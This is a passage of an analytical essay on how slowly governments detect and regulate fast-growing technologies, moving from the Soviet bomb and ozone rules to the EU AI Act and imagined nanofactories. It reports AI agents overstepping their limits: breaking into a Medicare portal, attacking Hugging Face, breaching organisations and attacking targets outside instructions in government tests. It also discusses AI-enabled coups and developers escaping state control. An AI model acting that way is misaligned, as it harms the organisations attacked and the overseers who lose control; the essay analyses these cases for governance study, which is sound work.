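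Soviet intelligence knew a great deal about a weapon that the American vice-president had never heard of. Secrecy often fails to keep information from a determined foreign government, which can recruit spies. It is often more effective at keeping information from a legislature, which mostly relies on officials to tell it things, and this weakens political control.

Most members of Congress would probably have approved the money even if they had known what it was for, since the country was at war and feared that Germany might build a bomb first. But with a year's notice, Truman could have thought about how to use the bomb, and what to tell the Soviet Union, before he had to decide. He lacked that year because Roosevelt chose not to tell him, not because the research moved too fast.

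### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

After the war, American analysts had to estimate when the Soviet Union would catch up. The task fell to the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the office's estimates, which became more precise and less accurate:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
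|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these papers. On 20 September, after radioactive dust from the explosion had reached American laboratories, the office issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

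Analysts had good evidence that the Soviets could be producing uranium on a large scale, but did not believe it. In January 1947, a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Only the extraction of uranium metal required that much pure calcium, and the quantity suggested that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But prewar geological surveys had convinced the analysts that the Soviet Union had too little uranium ore for this, so they concluded that it probably had, at best, a small experimental reactor. In fact, the Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals.

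Other mistakes pushed the estimate in the same direction. The analysts based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Until at least 1950, the CIA did not think that spying on the American project had helped the Soviets. Its July 1948 memorandum to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, also reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That may well have been true, but Stalin's impatience was weak evidence of when the first bomb would be ready.

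A large project can go unrecognized even when it leaves evidence. The Soviet atomic bomb project left industrial traces, and a source reported them more than two years before the first test. The reports didn't help because the people who read them already had a theory that led them to dismiss the evidence.

The United States did much better at detecting the test itself. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, made the air force responsible for detecting foreign nuclear activity. As Burr describes, aircraft began carrying filters that could catch radioactive dust. On 3 September 1949 a filter on a flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive traces. It was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused all the others. American and British scientists needed almost three weeks to be sure. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September,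 25 days after it happened. In *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R.* (1949), he said that Americans were entitled to know about all developments in atomic energy, so far as national security allowed, but he didn't explain how the government had found out.

The detection network had been operating routinely only since the spring. If the Soviets had tested their bomb a year earlier, the United States might not have noticed. They had wanted to keep the test secret because they feared the Americans would speed up their own programme, and their fear was justified. In April 1950 the government report NSC 68 recommended a huge increase in military spending, partly in response to the Soviet test.

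A correct estimate in 1947 could have brought that increase forward by two or three years. It probably couldn't have prevented the Soviet bomb, since the United States had too few bombs to be sure of winning a preventive war, and the Soviet Union had not accepted international inspections. The late warning did little damage mainly because Soviet production was slow. The country had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953.

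A late warning does more harm the faster the technology grows. If a rival's stock doubles in time T, a delay of length D lets it grow by a factor of 2^(D/T). The Soviet bomb took 25 days to confirm. With a doubling time of nine months, as for the early American stockpile, a stock grows about 7 percent in 25 days. With a doubling time of 15 hours, as in Phoenix's nanofactory design, it could double 40 times, a trillionfold increase, if energy and materials lasted. An intelligence service that took 25 days to confirm a nanofactory would therefore be far too late.

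### What governments can see of AI

The largest AI data centres are easier to find than the Soviet uranium mines were. They draw as much electricity as a city, and their owners often publicise them. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres with satellite pictures and public documents, lists the largest one in operation at about 946 megawatts. But satellite pictures can't show what the chips are doing, so a data centre that is answering customers' questions looks much the same as one that is training a more capable model.

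Governments can also test any model that a company has released, but it may be months behind the models the company has internally. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Outsiders learned how capable the model was when OpenAI chose to publish its work.

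Some governments learn more about AI models because companies give them access that the public doesn't have. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and with some of its safeguards switched off. In a simulated network, the model attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Testing the public version might not have revealed this. But the institute's access depends on the company's cooperation, and most governments have no such institute.

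The tests are also becoming less able to measure the best models. METR already considers its time-horizon measurements unreliable above 16 hours. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can no longer show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better, and a regulator could mistake scores levelling off near the maximum for a pause in progress.

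An intelligence explosion would probably begin with systems used only inside a company, which are the hardest to observe. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads are useful, but Anthropic chose what to measure and when to publish. A company that wanted to hide an acceleration could stop publishing such figures.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, systems that can run programs or use websites on their own. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, when OpenAI told it.

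Delays can also occur because a company doesn't know what its own systems have done. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

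Three sets of laws now require some disclosure from the developers of the most powerful models:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 2 August 2025, with fines for these developers possible from 2 August 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
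| **Who receives the report** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and release a report with each new model. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who warn the authorities about such risks, which could matter a great deal when only people inside the company know about them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year after California's law (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026), but developers must register from November 2026.

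The EU's AI Act requires the earliest notice of the three. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will need more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission can learn of such a model before it exists. However, the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and most of the Act's duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but not these duties.

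None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. New York's was not yet in force. California's requires developers to report incidents such as deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such harm more likely. Entering a health portal would probably not count unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI, and any report would have gone to an office in California. The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so such a law would not have helped Hugging Face during the attack.

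An earlier warning could not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal in June, but it would have let Australian officials check what the agent had seen, close the route it used and alert other agencies months sooner. It might have been useful abroad too, since OpenAI's agents also probed US government sites during the summer, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). For the attack on Hugging Face, better monitoring inside OpenAI would have helped more than a shorter legal deadline for reporting, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. Both better monitoring and a shorter deadline would have helped the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into.

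An intelligence explosion inside a company would be a harder test for these laws. Suppose the company's AI doubles in some measure of capability every four months, and the state receives a summary every three months. Just before a new summary arrives, officials' information is less than one doubling out of date. If the doubling time falls to a month, the AI's capability by that measure may be eight times what the last summary showed, and if it falls to a week, about 8,000 times, even if the company reports honestly and on time.

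## How long governments take to act

To control a dangerous technology they already know about, officials and legislators still have to agree that there is a problem, choose a rule, pass it, set up an agency to apply it, and enforce it against people who may resist. Each step can cause delay, and hurrying one may not help with the next.

Governments can take years to agree on a problem. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could break down the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this, and governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the gases, until September 1987.

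Choosing a rule is hard when nobody is sure what it should apply to. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream*, describes this difficulty for nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles and have little to do with assemblers. A regulator could define them by their size, by how they differ from the same substance in bulk, or by their use, and each definition would cover different products.

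The subject of a law may change while legislators are passing it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had not treated separately.

After a law passes, people still have to apply it. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit, were due to begin in August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

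### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, governments could easily change its course but tend not to know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Factories, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and the people who depend on it will fight to keep it.

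Synthetic pesticides such as DDT gave farmers larger harvests immediately, but researchers needed decades to establish the harm to people and wildlife. Bosso writes that Congress passed a pesticide law in 1947 and did not rework it until 1972, after two decades of accumulating evidence.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. Since nobody can foresee every harm, he wanted societies to keep alternatives available and to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that many small units leave more options open than a few very large plants. This advice fits power stations better than desktop factories that copy themselves. Each factory is small, but a government that found a fault in the design might have to track down every copy. A few huge data centres would be expensive to abandon, but officials would know where they were.

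### Whether law always falls behind

Some legal scholars think the law is falling further behind technology. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, writes that technologies are developing ever faster while legal oversight is, "if anything, slowing down". Legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to change their rules, and courts take years. As a result, some technologies are covered by outdated rules and others by none.

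In the United States, nanomaterials came under laws that Congress had written for ordinary chemicals about forty years earlier. Bosso thought fundamental reform was unlikely unless people perceived a crisis. Congress did revise the main chemicals law in June 2016, the same month his working paper came out. No sudden disaster had forced it to, but the revision had taken forty years.

The legal scholar Edward Parson is more hopeful. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he argues that although rules often lag behind, they usually catch up. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Estimated annual deaths in the United States from coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. The dangers were familiar, which helped. Even if a new kind of engine surprises everyone, its exhaust still contains substances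 that chemists know how to measure.

Governments have also managed some dangers they understood poorly. Nobody can calculate every way a nuclear power station might fail, but there are few stations, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. Parson expects the most trouble where a harm works in a previously unknown way, where it depends mainly on how people use a technology, or where one name covers many different activities. He places nanotechnology and artificial intelligence in the last group.

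A few companies build the most advanced AI in large, conspicuous data centres, which makes it somewhat like nuclear power. But its harms depend heavily on its users, and an inspector can learn little about them from a data centre's electricity consumption. Parson's optimism is also conditional, because he counts catching up as success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Polluted air can be cleaned, but a government that lets one company or state gain a decisive strategic advantage may not be able to undo it.

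### Five responses with dates

Here is how long some well-known responses took:

| Response | Clock starts | Government adopts the rule | Rule takes effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act | August 1945: the public learns of the bomb | August 1946 | January 1947: a civilian commission takes over | 1 year 5 months |
| US rules for recombinant DNA research | July 1974: scientists call for a pause | July 1976 | July 1976 | 2 years |
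| Montreal Protocol on CFCs | June 1974: Molina and Rowland's paper | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14 years 6 months |
| US reporting rule for nanoscale materials | December 2003: Congress funds research into benefits and risks | January 2017 | August 2017 | 13 years 8 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021: Commission's proposal | June 2024 | August 2026: enforcement powers begin | 5 years 3 months |
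| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | April 2021: Commission's proposal | June 2024 | December 2027, after postponement | 6 years 7 months |

The totals are only roughly comparable, because a scientific paper and a formal proposal are very different starting points. The AI Act's total would be much longer if it were counted from the first serious warnings about AI.

The quickest responses had unusual advantages. The American government already owned the atomic bomb and the factories that made it, so Congress did not have to overcome an established industry. In the second case, recombinant DNA research, the scientists themselves asked for rules. This research joins genes from different organisms, and some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might spread cancer. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) describes how more than a hundred scientists met in 1973 to discuss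 the risks. The next year, leading researchers called for a moratorium on the most worrying experiments. Their colleagues generally observed it until guidelines were drawn up at a second meeting in 1975. The National Institutes of Health then adopted the guidelines for the research it funded.

The table also leaves out partial measures, which sometimes came years before the final rules. Biologists stopped the riskiest experiments two years before the official rules, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, a decade before the Montreal Protocol took effect.

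The five famous cases in the table can't show whether the law is slowing down. The two fastest responses are among the oldest, which fits Marchant's view, but the Montreal Protocol is older than the AI Act and took almost three times as long. In these cases, a response often took many years, even after somebody had warned of the danger.

### What the EU had enforced by December 2026

The European Commission's main powers over developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests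 for information*.

The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents were the office's first serious test. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic what their agents had done, but some lawyers doubted that the Act covers models still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model got out and affected the European market, as had happened with Hugging Face. A court may have to decide whether that reading is right.

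By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to go on to evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market. They also asked it to check developers' claims independently, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

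By early December 2026, more than five and a half years after the proposal, the Commission had apparently not fined any developer of a general-purpose model or removed any such model from the market. Its enforcement against these companies consisted mainly of asking questions. That is a reasonable way to begin an investigation, and four months is not long for one, but it shows that the first penalty can come long after a law officially takes effect.

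The EU can move faster when people agree. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). The same day, the Commission used an older law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The EU probably moved faster here largely because the harm was easy to recognise and few people would defend it.

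### What a delay means at different speeds

A slow response has the same effect as a late warning. During a delay of length D, the technology grows by a factor of 2^(D/T):

| Doubling time (T) | Growth in one week | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty years | 1.001 times | 1.04 times | 1.2 times |
| Seven months | 1.02 times | 3.3 times | 380 times |
| Four months | 1.04 times | 8 times | 33,000 times |

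If a technology doubles in scale every twenty years, it will change little during the five years legislators might spend on a law. If it doubles every four months, it will grow about 33,000-fold in that time. The length of the tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about that fast, and it grew more than 270-fold between March 2023 and spring 2026. Over the same period, the EU's AI Act went from a draft to a law, but its main enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

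These factors do not measure danger, and growth may stop long before five years have passed. Some rules also keep working despite growth. A ban on helping people make biological weapons applies to weak and strong models alike, and a duty to report every large training run does not need rewriting as runs get larger. The rules most likely to become outdated are those that name particular products or rely on tests that the next model will pass easily.

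The delay matters most if the owner eventually becomes strong enough to ignore the rule. Suppose a technology has to grow by a factor of k between the moment its dangers become obvious and the moment its owner can defy the government. The government then has

W = T × log2(k)

in which to act, where W is the length of this window. If k is about a thousand, the window lasts ten doublings. That is 200 years if T is twenty years, nearly six years at seven months, and three years and four months at four months. At the 15-hour doubling time of Phoenix's nanofactory, it is about six days. A government that needs five years would therefore be in time at seven months and much too late at four.

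Nobody knows k for AI or nanotechnology, and it depends partly on the government. If the owner needs the public electricity grid or chips from a friendly country, it may have to grow much more before it can defy the government. In this modern version of Collingridge's dilemma, a short doubling time leaves very little time to act between when the harms become clear and when it is too late.

### Acting without a new law

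A government can sometimes act in less than five years by using powers it already has. On 11 September 2001, the first hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. Less than an hour later, American air traffic authorities ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land at the nearest airport. No one had ever given such an order, but about 4,500 aircraft soon landed safely. Ten weeks after the attacks, President Bush signed a law creating a new airport security agency, which took another year to put its own staff at the country's passenger checkpoints.

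The order worked because almost everything it required already existed. Controllers had the authority to give it, they could speak to the pilots by radio, and the pilots were used to obeying them. The attacks were also on live television, so nobody had to spend time establishing that there was a problem.

Some of these conditions hold for AI. Prosecutors can already charge people who use AI to break into computers, and victims can sue a company whose product harms them, although a lawsuit usually comes after the damage. The American government can also restrict exports without waiting for Congress. In October 2022 it announced broad controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and the main parts took effect within two weeks. If AI doubled every four months, it would have grown by less than a tenth in those two weeks.

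Emergency powers work best when a government needs to stop something it can find. They are less useful when officials disagree about whether there is an emergency, or when the dangerous activity looks like ordinary business. Using them also takes equipment and trained people. A ministry may have the legal power to shut down a data centre but no one who can tell whether a copy of an AI model hosted there is running elsewhere. Molecular manufacturing would allow less time for mistakes. According to a chapter on the Foresight Institute's website, it could take a weapon from working prototype to mass production in days. If manufacturing capacity doubled every 15 hours, it would grow more than 2,000-fold during a week's delay.

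Acting quickly also has drawbacks. Reynolds gives the example of a July 1995 magazine cover story about pornography on the internet. The study behind it was later discredited, but the story helped persuade Congress to pass the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed in February 1996. Seven months is very fast for an American law, but the Supreme Court struck down the act's main provisions the next year, and it accomplished little of what its supporters wanted.

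### Reynolds's three futures for nanotechnology

Reynolds, a law professor, compared three ways a government might respond to molecular nanotechnology: prohibition, military control, and moderate regulation of civilian research. He mainly asked which would work best, but the three also differ in how soon a government could start them.

Reynolds thought prohibition was hopeless. A ban on assemblers alone would allow nearly all the research that leads to them, while a broad ban would hit computer chips and biotechnology. Laboratories could do the work with computers and cheap microscopes, so inspectors would have no equivalent of a uranium plant to look for. They might find more distinctive equipment at a later stage, but he thought a ban would no longer be credible by then. A ban would also have to stop everyone, because even one that stopped 99.999 percent of the research might leave the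 technology to hostile states alone.

Military control could probably begin soonest, because a defence ministry already has money, secure laboratories and rules for keeping secrets. The American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it. In 1953 a scientist who had left the weapons programme did some calculations in his own laboratory, realised they must be secret and asked the government for an approved safe to keep them in. Officials were in turmoil, because he no longer had a security clearance and so could not legally possess his own results.

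Reynolds expected such rules to work even worse for nanotechnology, which more people understand and can experiment with. He thought military products would be less reliable because fewer people would test them. He also worried that if nanotechnology produced a cure for ageing, a military monopoly might let the Pentagon offer secret treatments to its political supporters.

Reynolds preferred the third approach, which he modelled on the regulation of recombinant DNA. Researchers would follow professional guidelines, officials would supervise the riskiest work, and designers would build in safeguards, such as a limit on how many generations of copies a device could make. Regulators would start with modest rules and improve them with experience. He pointed out that the biotechnology industry had flourished under such rules and that the epidemics people feared had never happened.

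It is less clear that this would work during a fast transition. Biologists had years to learn that most of their early fears were exaggerated, and a mistake in one laboratory did not give its owner military power. Gradual improvement needs several rounds of trial and error, and a technology that doubles every 15 hours might not leave time for even one. Reynolds's approach therefore depends on starting early. A Foresight Institute workshop began drafting guidelines in 1999, and he valued them partly because they would at least give panicked legislators something sensible to copy.

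### Japan after 1853

A country can adapt to a new technology even if its government falls in the process. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into what is now Tokyo Bay with four warships, two of them steam-powered, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, had kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. It could not stop Perry's ships and signed a treaty the following March.

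The shogun's government saw the danger and reacted quickly. Within months it lifted its old ban on building large ships. In 1855 it opened a naval school with Dutch instructors, and it soon bought steamships. But regional lords could buy foreign weapons too, and many samurai, the hereditary warrior class, despised the shogun for giving in. In January 1868 an alliance led by two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, took power in the emperor's name and then defeated the shogun's forces in a civil war.

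The new government modernised the country much more thoroughly. It abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, and in 1905 Japan won its war against Russia. *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with an AI governance researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Japan to illustrate how military competition pushes societies to adopt technologies they have avoided. That seems right about Japan as a country, but the shogun had lost power by then.

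The shogunate had fourteen and a half years, more than twice as long as the EU will have taken to bring most of its high-risk AI rules into effect. It already had heavy debts and resentful lords, so steamships were not the only cause of its fall. But its opponents in Japan could also get the new weapons, and the humiliation of 1853 gave them a cause. In 1876 even the samurai on the winning side lost what they had fought for, when the new government ended the samurai's hereditary payments and forbade most of them to carry swords.

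## Who controls the technology inside the leading country

The shogun lost power to other Japanese who had bought the same foreign weapons. A country that leads in AI or molecular manufacturing could face a similar struggle at home. The company that develops the technology might escape the government's control, or the government might control the company but no longer be accountable to its citizens. Preventing the first outcome can make the second more likely, because a government that can force any developer to obey has one fewer obstacle to abusing its power.

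### A state project or a company

Drexler assumed that some government would end up effectively controlling the leading organisation, which could be true no matter who invented the technology. Others wanted governments involved from the start. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Neil Jacobstein called in 1992 for a "peacetime Manhattan Project" in which industry and governments from several countries would develop molecular manufacturing together.

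In *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), Michael Vassar predicted that a company would very probably build the first nanofactory, simply because companies were developing most new technologies. He attributed governments' many military inventions during and after the Second World War to wartime pressure and much closer ties between government and industry. He argued that government programmes to cure cancer and AIDS or to develop fusion power and space travel had failed almost completely in the previous thirty years.

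That is too harsh on governments. Publicly funded research helped turn AIDS from a usually fatal disease into a treatable one, and the American military built the GPS satellites. Companies also did not rush to build assemblers. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle knew of only one, Zyvex, that had explicitly made this a long-term aim. But Vassar's general prediction fits AI well, since private companies built the leading American systems and the government became their customer.

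Drexler and Vassar can both be right if a company makes the breakthrough and the government then takes control. The outcome would then depend on how long the company has before the government acts, and on what the company does in that time.

Vassar expected the company that built the nanofactory to be a few years ahead of any imitator. It could hide its success by continuing expensive public research after the nanofactory worked, while it sold diamonds and slightly better computers. Later, floating solar plants making fuel for the world market would bring in enough money to buy "both public opinion and political influence", as far as anyone can buy these quickly. The company could break regulations and have its lawyers delay the fines until they no longer mattered. It could also borrow so much that interest rates rose and governments found it harder to pay for their own work. Vassar wanted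 secrecy partly because he feared arms races and self-copying robots if the technology spread.

He also considered what would happen if a state tried to seize the technology. No employee would know enough to build a nanofactory alone, and the company would stop trading with any country that stole one, though he thought it unwise to threaten a country like the United States directly. This is the weakest part of his plan, because a government could arrest the company's directors without understanding how a nanofactory works. The plan works mainly if officials remain unaware or undecided until the company is strong enough to prevent such arrests, which is easier to imagine over a few months than over several years.

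### What a state can use against a developer

A government has several ways to stop a company, and speed affects them differently:

| Means | What it requires | Effect of a faster transition |
|---|---|---|
| Force, such as raids and arrests | Officials who know whom to stop, and where | They have less time to find out, but police need no new law |
| Licences | A rule that covers the product | An existing rule can work within hours, while a new licensing system may come years too late |
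| Seizure | People who can run what the state has taken | A legal dispute may outlast the transition |
| Contracts | A company that needs the government's money | A company that quickly becomes rich can do without it |
| Control of electricity and chips | A company that cannot supply its own | Withholding new chips does little if software is improving on the old ones, but cutting off the power still works immediately |

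Seizure has an American precedent. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no power to do this, and he returned them. The mills hardly changed in that time, but an AI system whose capability doubled every week would improve more than 200-fold. Whoever controlled it while the judges deliberated might by then be able to defy their ruling.

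In 2026 the US government used licences and contracts against Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain an export licence before any foreign person, in the US or abroad, could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses the jailbreak had exposed were relatively simple and that other companies' models could also find them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

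Anthropic nevertheless obeyed, disabling both models worldwide while calling the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026) reported the suspension shortly after midnight in Washington, less than seven hours after the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, though Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations. *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI agreed to a similar government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, but said that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

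A government can therefore act within hours if it has a suitable law, knows what it wants to stop, and is dealing with a company that obeys. Seven hours is less than half the doubling time of Phoenix's nanofactory. But Fable 5 was already on public sale, so officials did not have to discover that it existed. The order also covered only foreigners' access, so it did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models for research, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

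Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the military use its AI system, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

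Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked these measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled the designation illegal, finding that the government had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted that days before Hegseth called the company a security risk, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to make it supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different legal power. That ruling let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from defence work but did not exclude it from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

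The courts gave Anthropic some protection within a month but took six months to issue the first full ruling. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude took the lead in a quarter of the company's AI research over roughly the same period. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried to defy the state, so these disputes are evidence for Drexler's assumption at 2026 levels of capability, but not strong evidence of what would happen if a company became stronger than the state.

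### What a fast transition could give the developer

A developer in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have resources that no AI company had in 2026, but some of them would be no more useful in a fast transition than in a slow one.

Money may buy less political power in a fast transition than in a slow one. Even if a company's machines doubled every month, its political power would struggle to grow as fast as its fortune, because legislatures take time to pass laws and elections happen on fixed dates. A company that grew rich over ten years could finance several election campaigns and hire many retired officials. An AI system could write a different message to every voter overnight, but most voters could act on it only at the next election. Persuasion might work faster on the few officials who had to decide that week whether to shut the company down.

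Hacking benefits much more from speed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for Forethought, points out that a group with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else might find weaknesses in many systems at once. Defenders can use the same capabilities to find and repair these weaknesses, but only if they have access to those capabilities and enough time. If the attacker's AI improves within weeks, most repairs will come too late.

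Officials become dependent on a developer more gradually, as agencies hand their work to its AI systems and lose the staff who used to do it. In June 2026, American agencies could manage without Mythos 5 for about two weeks. A government that had relied on one supplier for ten years might be unable to collect taxes or run its air defences if it shut that supplier down. A very fast transition would leave less time for such dependence to develop, so an ambitious company might do better with a slow rise than a sudden one, as long as nobody stopped it on the way.

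### Rulers who need nobody

If the government wins this contest, it could become a danger to its own citizens. Drexler warned that a state with assemblers and advanced AI would no longer need them. Until now, even a selfish ruler has had a reason to treat people tolerably, because he might otherwise lose his income or face a mutiny. Drexler added that mass killing had been expensive and difficult to organise, and that technology would make it easy. Totalitarian states killed millions of their own people in the twentieth century, when they still needed workers, so he did not expect them to show more restraint once they no longer did.

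The speed at which people lose this leverage can be put in numbers. Suppose people produce a fixed amount, and machines that need no human workers produce m times as much. If everybody went on strike, the country would lose the share

h = 1/(1 + m)

of its output. When machines produce a ninth as much as people do, a general strike stops 90 percent of output. When they produce nine times as much as people do, it stops only 10 percent. Between these two points, m grows 81-fold, which takes a little over six doublings. That is about 127 years if the machines' output doubles every twenty years, but only about two years if it doubles every four months, less than one American presidential term.

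Some workers would keep more leverage than this suggests, because a few hundred power grid engineers can halt far more than their share of output. Vassar expected the change to take longer, guessing that nanofactories would make 10 to 20 percent of American jobs obsolete within a year and 60 to 80 percent within a decade, even without powerful AI. He did not say how he reached these figures.

Davidson and colleagues compare the danger to the "resource curse" in some countries that are rich in oil or minerals. A government that can live on oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens, and often becomes less accountable to them. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies might also become less accountable. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Democracies also spend large sums on pensioners, most of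 whom no longer work or fight. Pensioners can vote, so politicians who want to win elections have to care about them.

Voting can therefore protect people whose work nobody needs. But an election removes a president only if soldiers, police and officials obey the result. Drexler's argument is strongest where machines have replaced the soldiers, police and officials too.

### Three ways to need fewer accomplices

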